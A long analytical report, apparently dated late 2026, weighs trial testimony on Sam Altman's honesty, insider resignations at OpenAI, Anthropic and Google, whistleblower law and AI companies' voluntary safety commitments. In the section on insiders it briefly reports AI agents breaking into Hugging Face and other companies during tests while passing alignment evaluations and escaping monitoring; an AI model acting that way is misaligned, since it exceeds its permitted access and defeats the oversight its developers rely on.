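OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then asked him how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had told the board that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never checked it with Lightcap, and he didn't speak to several other people whose experiences he described. When Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

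He did have some first-hand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he regarded this as lying, but his own lawyer objected and the questioning moved on. Telling two people different things can be deceit, but it can also be indecision or a wish to avoid an argument. Another complaint in the memo concerned Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then at OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to take over all research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. That may be bad management, but it is hard to see it as a lie. (Sutskever's impression was that the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.)

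The directors do not seem to have obtained the missing information. Sutskever had suggested that they talk to particular colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had, and he called the process leading to the dismissal "rushed". WilmerHale reached much the same view. Before dismissing its chief executive for dishonesty, a board should question the people he supposedly lied to or about.

Sutskever still stood by the charge. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that at the trial he confirmed spending about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty. He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

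### Murati's memo and deposition

Sutskever's memo relies heavily on Murati as a source, so her own evidence matters more than his. It consists of a 2022 document and a video deposition that the jurors watched.

In September 2022 she wrote a memo for Altman alone about his leadership. According to The Standard, she complained that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals etc generates chaos and churn", and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. The memo is valuable evidence because she wrote it when there was no lawsuit to win and she was not trying to persuade a board to dismiss anyone. But the published passages describe a disorganised manager, a much milder charge than the one Sutskever made a year later.

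In her deposition, Murati was asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman honest. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that she also said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said, "No."

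Murati's testimony is the most serious against Altman, because she is the person he was speaking to and it concerns a safety check. Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, in a section on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, about it. He also admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. His account therefore adds almost nothing to Murati's, and hers leaves open at least one innocent explanation, that Altman misunderstood what the lawyers had told him. Kwon's evidence and the safety board's own records would do much to settle the matter.

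### Altman's outside investments

Musk's lawyers also argued, citing financial records, that Altman had used his position to benefit companies he partly owned. Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) puts his stake in the fusion power company Helion Energy at $1.7 billion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the questioning also covered the payments company Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras.

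The hardest case is Helion, whose board Altman chaired until recently. The technology news site GeekWire reports that he acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. He holds no direct shares in OpenAI, which can make a conflict of interest worse, because an executive who owns a large part of a supplier and none of the customer would gain personally if the customer paid too much. People sometimes take his lack of shares as proof that he is not in it for the money.

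A conflict of interest does not show that anyone exploited it or hid it. Altman testified that he generally recused himself when his interests might clash with OpenAI's. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent a note listing his conflicts before the board updated its conflict-of-interest policy. Minutes showing who negotiated each deal and who approved the price would be better evidence than either man's word. The week before Altman testified, the House oversight committee asked him for information on OpenAI's policies for preventing conflicts of interest.

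### Altman's answer

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and said he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. Molo asked whether he always told the truth. According to Ruwitch, he answered that there had surely been occasions when he had not. Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so. Almost anyone answering honestly would have to give the first of these answers, although both sound damaging in a headline.

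Altman also testified that Musk had pushed for control of OpenAI and for a merger with Tesla. Altman said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by then, also described Musk's demand for a controlling stake as aggressive. This testimony weakens Musk's claim to be defending a charity, but it has no bearing on whether Altman misled his board.

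Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Achiam's experience is compatible with Murati's, since someone who misleads a few colleagues about a few things will usually be truthful with most people.

### A verdict about dates

The jury did not rule on any of this. It first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and after less than two hours its nine members unanimously found that he had missed the three-year limit. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made the final decision. She adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

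Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains that if Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have gone on to consider whether the founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) describes the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

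Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said outside the court that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk announced an appeal and wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned promises to a donor, and might have barely addressed what Altman told his directors in 2023.

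### The New Yorker investigation

A month before Altman testified, the *New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had spoken to more than 100 people, and to Altman many times. They also drew on internal memos, including Sutskever's and Amodei's. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

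In the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said they had found no single "smoking gun". Most of their sources said they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. In one anecdote, he claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke.

Farrow also reports more serious allegations, that Altman concealed some of his financial interests and deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Critics inside OpenAI told the reporters that its leaders had once considered starting a bidding war for artificial general intelligence among world powers, including China and Russia. Some staff threatened to resign over the plan. OpenAI responded that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and Farrow accepts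 that nothing came of it. It is alarming that senior people were willing to discuss the plan, but they rejected it, so it is weak evidence that they acted recklessly.

Marantz also described a contradiction in Altman's conduct in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Altman publicly backed Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Whether that was duplicitous depends on the terms he sought. He could have sought the contract with the same limits without contradicting himself, though his public supporters might still have wanted to know about the negotiations.

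Altman's early warnings that AI might kill everyone, which helped him recruit worried researchers, pose a similar problem. He now talks mostly about the benefits, and Marantz concluded that he was either lying then or is lying now. That conclusion seems too quick, because people change their minds, and Altman says he has had to adapt to changing circumstances. A better test would be whether he told different audiences different things in the same month, which Farrow says happened often.

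Farrow's verdict was milder than the article's title might suggest. He did not see Altman as a villain, and thought that Altman "often believes what he is saying in the moment". Altman himself spoke of being a people-pleaser and said he had changed over time. If Farrow is right, many of Altman's statements were not lies, but that is a weak defence for someone running an AI company. A person who sincerely believes whatever suits the current conversation is no safer to rely on than a liar, and may be harder to catch.

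### Who the witnesses were

The trial testimony was sworn, so it carries more weight than the interviews. But nearly everyone who spoke about Altman's honesty had a stake in how it was judged.

| Witness | Evidence about Altman | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Not always honest; misreported legal advice about a safety review | Runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Ilya Sutskever | Showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence; owns about $7 billion of OpenAI |
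| Helen Toner | Showed a "pattern of behavior" in his honesty and resistance to oversight | Lost her board seat when he returned |
| Elon Musk | Assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | Owns a rival, xAI |
| Joshua Achiam | Honest in all their direct dealings | OpenAI official |
| Bret Taylor | Forthright about his conflicts of interest | Chairs OpenAI's board |

Murati and Sutskever's rivalry with OpenAI is a reason to treat their evidence with caution but not to dismiss it, because they wrote their memos while they still worked there, before either had a competing company to promote. Sutskever also held OpenAI shares, so testimony that hurt the company could have cost him a fortune. That risk makes his criticism of Altman more credible, but it also gave him a reason to make concessions to OpenAI's lawyer, as did his belief that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

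A month before Altman's dismissal, Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. He also testified that in the days after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Amodei and other Anthropic leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Anthropic's side was excited and that Toner was the most supportive director, but he did not know who had approached whom. The talks ended quickly. None of this shows that Toner's complaints about Altman were false, but a rival company came close to benefiting from the crisis.

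Musk had the most to gain, because a win would have unwound the corporate structure of a company that competes with his own for staff, customers and investors. xAI was also suing OpenAI over trade secrets. The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal the secrets. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July. Farrow said that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries of Musk, had also circulated damaging personal claims about Altman, and that months of reporting turned up no evidence for them. (Musk declined to be interviewed.) Anonymous complaints about Altman therefore need particular care, because some may repeat a competitor's material.

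The eight witnesses are also weaker evidence than they would be if each had separately caught Altman in a lie, because some of what they said may have come from Murati. She supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, and Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the board's decision. Murati, Sutskever and the directors all dealt directly with Altman, so the complaints do not all have a single source. Still, the record would be stronger if more people had checked the claims, even if there were fewer accusers.

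### From complaints to safety decisions

The testimony makes it likely that several senior people who worked closely with Altman stopped believing what he told them. That matters for safety even if WilmerHale was right that concerns about a product did not lead to his dismissal. Outside directors learn about test results and release plans largely from the company's executives. If they cannot rely on the chief executive's account, they cannot tell whether a release is safe, and they may have good reason to act before anything goes wrong.

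Concluding that OpenAI released dangerous models or hid test results would require much more evidence. A critic would have to show that Altman said something false about a particular risk, that he knew it was false, and that someone made a worse decision because of it. The safety board episode comes closest to meeting that standard. Murati's testimony supports the first point, but she evidently did not stay deceived, and Sutskever could not say whether the model had skipped its review.

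The trial was unlikely to produce much evidence about OpenAI's safety decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The shortage of such evidence therefore does not suggest that OpenAI made those decisions well.

Sutskever doubted that a change of leader would solve the problem. He told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that choosing among the candidates will be "like choosing between different politicians". In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed a chief executive they could not trust, but the staff and Microsoft got him reinstated in four days.

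## What employees who resigned or spoke out have said

Sutskever and Murati testified under oath about one executive. Most other insiders who criticise AI developers do so in posts, essays and open letters, and usually blame a whole company or the whole industry. Nobody cross-examined them, so their evidence is weaker in form, but it covers more companies and much of it is more recent.

### Equity and silence in 2024

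Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that the company had put product launches ahead of safety.

Reporters then found that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that signers also had to keep the agreement secret (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

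After the press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their earned shares, removed the clause from its standard exit papers, and released most of those who had signed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to former employees' shares. The essayist Gwern objects that OpenAI kept the power to bar former employees from ever selling their shares, and had not given it up by July 2025. If so, the company still had strong leverage over them, because shares they cannot sell are worth little.

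In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas the dangers that worried them came from conduct that was still legal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could publish about risk. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

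### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Many earlier critics had worked on safety, but Coxon had helped build the abilities he was warning about. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

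Coxon's complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic differ. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". In a TIME interview, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly. He said OpenAI was more guarded, partly because of leaks, and that more of its staff were there only for the money or had not thought much about the danger. Recklessness usually means seeing a danger and going ahead anyway, and on Coxon's account that describes Anthropic better than OpenAI, even though his description of Anthropic sounds kinder.

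He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misdeed. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says he never saw it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expects competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but not fake. "Whistleblower" is a slightly misleading word, since he revealed little that the companies had hidden.

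One of his claims does concern honesty. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit to fear in private. If he is right, the public hears a milder account of the danger than colleagues do. But Altman and Dario Amodei both expressed the fear publicly when they signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

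Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation, which is a fair answer to people who think such warnings are advertising for a powerful product. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right.

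Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a similar warning. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because the public had by then turned against data centres, and points out that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. The post's popularity is therefore no evidence that Coxon is right. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

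### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who runs another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

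The 10% figure should be judged separately from the missing plan because it is a personal estimate of an unprecedented event. Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The estimate is not unusual, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. But insiders have been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

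Hubinger said that Anthropic lacks a plan, and he is one of the people who would know if one existed. He said this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a more reassuring answer would have suited it better.

Anthropic issued no corporate response to Coxon's resignation at the time, according to The Next Web. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

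### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing products and repairing the safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

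OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not really answer Robinson, who objects to the method of strengthening practices after they fail. A better defence of the method is that small early failures teach a company things it could not have learned from testing. That defence works as long as the failures stay small enough to recover from, and Robinson thinks they will not.

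Two days before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's finding that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

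Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied misconduct in an open letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports their warning that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal before the dismissals. OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a written rule that their team had long ignored. If so, the important question is whether OpenAI had punished anyone else for breaking it.

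In an earlier case that is just as hard to judge from outside, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026 who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to the radio station KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

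### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from three former insiders while it considered a package of AI bills. Coxon came voluntarily, and the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

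Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Kokotajlo discussed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He said the agents had received "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

Turner's account was the most specific. He had opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon that, he said, contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. Outsiders can check this account because Turner named the people and the document.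 If the account is true, it shows that one employee's objections had little influence on one contract, but it does not show bad faith, since large companies leave reviews unfinished for many reasons.

### Whether to leave or stay

Three days after the hearing, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, published a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's belief that it must win because only it would use the technology morally, which cannot be true of them all.

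Bengio also has an interest here, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and the letter invites readers to join such work. But he concedes that people have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Employees who stay mostly justify their choice by pointing to the race between AI developers, applying the reckless-rival argument to their own careers. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, describes the dilemma his friends in safety research face in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and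 if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

Whether safety staff should stay at an AI company depends largely on whether they change what it does. Turner's experience at Google counts against staying. Hubinger's reply to Coxon counts somewhat in favour, because a former employee could not have described the state of Anthropic's plans with the same authority. If everyone who cares most about safety followed Bengio's advice and left, the models would remain with people who care less about it.

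Benton chose a middle course and is joining the outside evaluator METR. He thinks independent checks can change the companies' incentives. But his move adds to the personal ties between METR and Anthropic that sceptics object to.

Other employees have stayed and signed letters. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The programmer Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing a letter that their boss signs or helps to draft, and this one did not ask any company to act alone. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees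 took a greater risk earlier in the year, when they urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Their letter was titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

### Which claims others have confirmed

Estimates of extinction risk attract the most attention, but the insiders' claims about what companies did are more useful for judging the companies' conduct.

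| Claim | Made by | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tied earned shares to silence | Kokotajlo, Saunders | OpenAI changed its contracts |
| Staff privately fear that AI could kill everyone | Coxon | Hubinger, Marks and Benton agree, but all three come from Anthropic |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Marks says researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems |
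| OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in | Kokotajlo | OpenAI's own report shows that its monitoring did not flag the agents |
| Companies check AI-written code less carefully | Coxon | Rests on his testimony |
| Google signed before assessing Turner's proposals | Turner | Rests on his testimony |
| The three OpenAI researchers did not mishandle information | The researchers | OpenAI says its investigation found that they did |

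Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said developers run models internally without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed cases of this. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI described its safeguards as "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when the models hacked three companies during tests.

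None of the confirmed claims shows that an executive lied. The exit contracts come closest to bad faith, because they required people to keep the agreement secret as well as obey it. The other confirmed claims suggest recklessness more than bad faith, and several apply to more than one company.

Coxon, Turner and Hubinger agree on the facts but not on the risk. Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%. These estimates are for somewhat different events, but they still suggest that people who have worked inside a leading developer can disagree about how large the risk is.

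### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers think it is reckless and ten of them resign publicly, readers will see ten alarming letters and hear nothing from the other 990, most of whom disagree. People who leave for other reasons, such as a better salary or a shorter commute, rarely post about it.

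The people who stay are just as unrepresentative as those who leave. The most worried have already gone, and some of those who remain may have talked themselves into a comfortable view. Bengio says he did this for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. Employees with shares also have a financial reason to do so. By September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly heading for a valuation of close to $2 trillion, so its shareholding employees had a lot to lose from a slowdown. Coxon found an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, many of whom shared his worries but kept working.

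Employees who leave have interests of their own. Kokotajlo now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Coxon hopes to do similar work. A reputation for having seen the danger early is valuable in that work, and admitting a mistake would damage it. Friendship also matters on both sides. Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity. Hubinger used to manage him, so Benton is well placed to judge but is not a neutral witness.

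Statements that go against the speaker's interests therefore deserve extra weight, such as Hubinger's admission about his own employer or Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Anonymous warnings are harder to weigh. RealClearPolitics' *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) reports that an unnamed insider wrote in the Guardian in November 2026 that companies were sidelining safeguards for profit. Anonymity protects the insider from retaliation, but readers cannot tell what the insider was in a position to know. An anonymous survey of every employee at a company, run by an outside body, would be far better evidence than resignation letters.

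### What protects employees who speak

SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. The quarterly updates give directors a source of information besides the chief executive. But the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and the company could often work it out.

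SB 53 also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The law bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who finds a serious lie in a safety report can report it to the state's attorney general.

The protection is narrower when the danger breaks no law. It covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hubinger would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. The law does not explicitly cover public statements, so neither could count on it to protect a post on X.

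A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, and SB 53 shifts the burden of proof towards the employer, which would help in disputes like those over OpenAI's dismissals. Winshell writes that the law protects workers only after harm has occurred. That seems too harsh, since the Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering dangers that have not yet caused harm. But Winshell is right that the law leaves out contractors and does not mention the loss of equity, which OpenAI threatened.

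The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further and protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

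Non-disparagement agreements remain a threat outside OpenAI. In March 2025, news outlets reported that Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, over her critical memoir *Careless People*. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because she had signed such an agreement when she left. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the arbitrator ruled on the contract, not on whether her account was true. Winshell cites a later Washington Post report that former employees who exposed Meta's conduct faced years of unemployment and financial hardship because of its legal tactics.

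SB 53 bans contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The ban would mostly not protect a memoir about how executives behave. An employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may therefore be free to tell the attorney general that a model could kill thousands of people, but not to tell a newspaper that the chief executive ignored the warning.

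## Safety promises compared with what companies did

A company's published promises are easier to check than the accounts of former employees, which mostly describe events that outsiders never saw. Anyone can compare a published promise with what the company did next. Since 2023 AI developers have made many voluntary commitments, which no law obliges them to make or keep. Outsiders can still misjudge whether a company kept its word if they mistake its silence for a breach, or a vague promise for a firm one.

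### The White House commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

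*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its models. Two of the researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

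The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% instead, which cannot be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, the average is at most 20.8%.)

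A zero means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise. That is weak evidence of a breach, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. A company with excellent security also has a legitimate reason to keep quiet about it. Meta also scored zero on securing model weights, but it was giving away the weights of its best models at the time, so it had less to protect.

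A company's failure to publish information is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to report publicly. Even OpenAI failed two of the seven questions on public reporting, those on its model's limitations and appropriate uses. These failures come closer to a breach, although the researchers had to decide how much detail was enough.

High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that generate them and could pass without doing anything. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores don't measure whether any company changed its behavior because of its promise. For example, OpenAI would probably have tested its models anyway.

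### Broken, revised and vague promises

A company breaks a promise when it violates one that is still in force. xAI did this in a small way in 2025. In February it published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it did not publish the revision until August.

A more serious case is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had planned to use the computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team within one. The allegation is plausible, and the company's computing records would show whether it is true.

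A company revises a promise when it changes the wording before doing something the old wording ruled out. It has then kept its word in a literal sense. Revision is sometimes right, because a rule written for the models of 2023 may make little sense for those of 2026. Whether a revision is fair depends on how openly the company announces it, what reason it gives, and whether others had already relied on the old wording.

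Almost no conduct would clearly breach a vague promise. For example, the White House signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what powers the teams would get. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and found one only at Google and Inflection. The other 14 companies could reasonably reply that they had never agreed to that test.

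Critics often mistakenly call all three "broken promises". Only the first is strong evidence against a company's integrity, and most disputes about AI developers concern the other two.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's revision is the most disputed. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In other words, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

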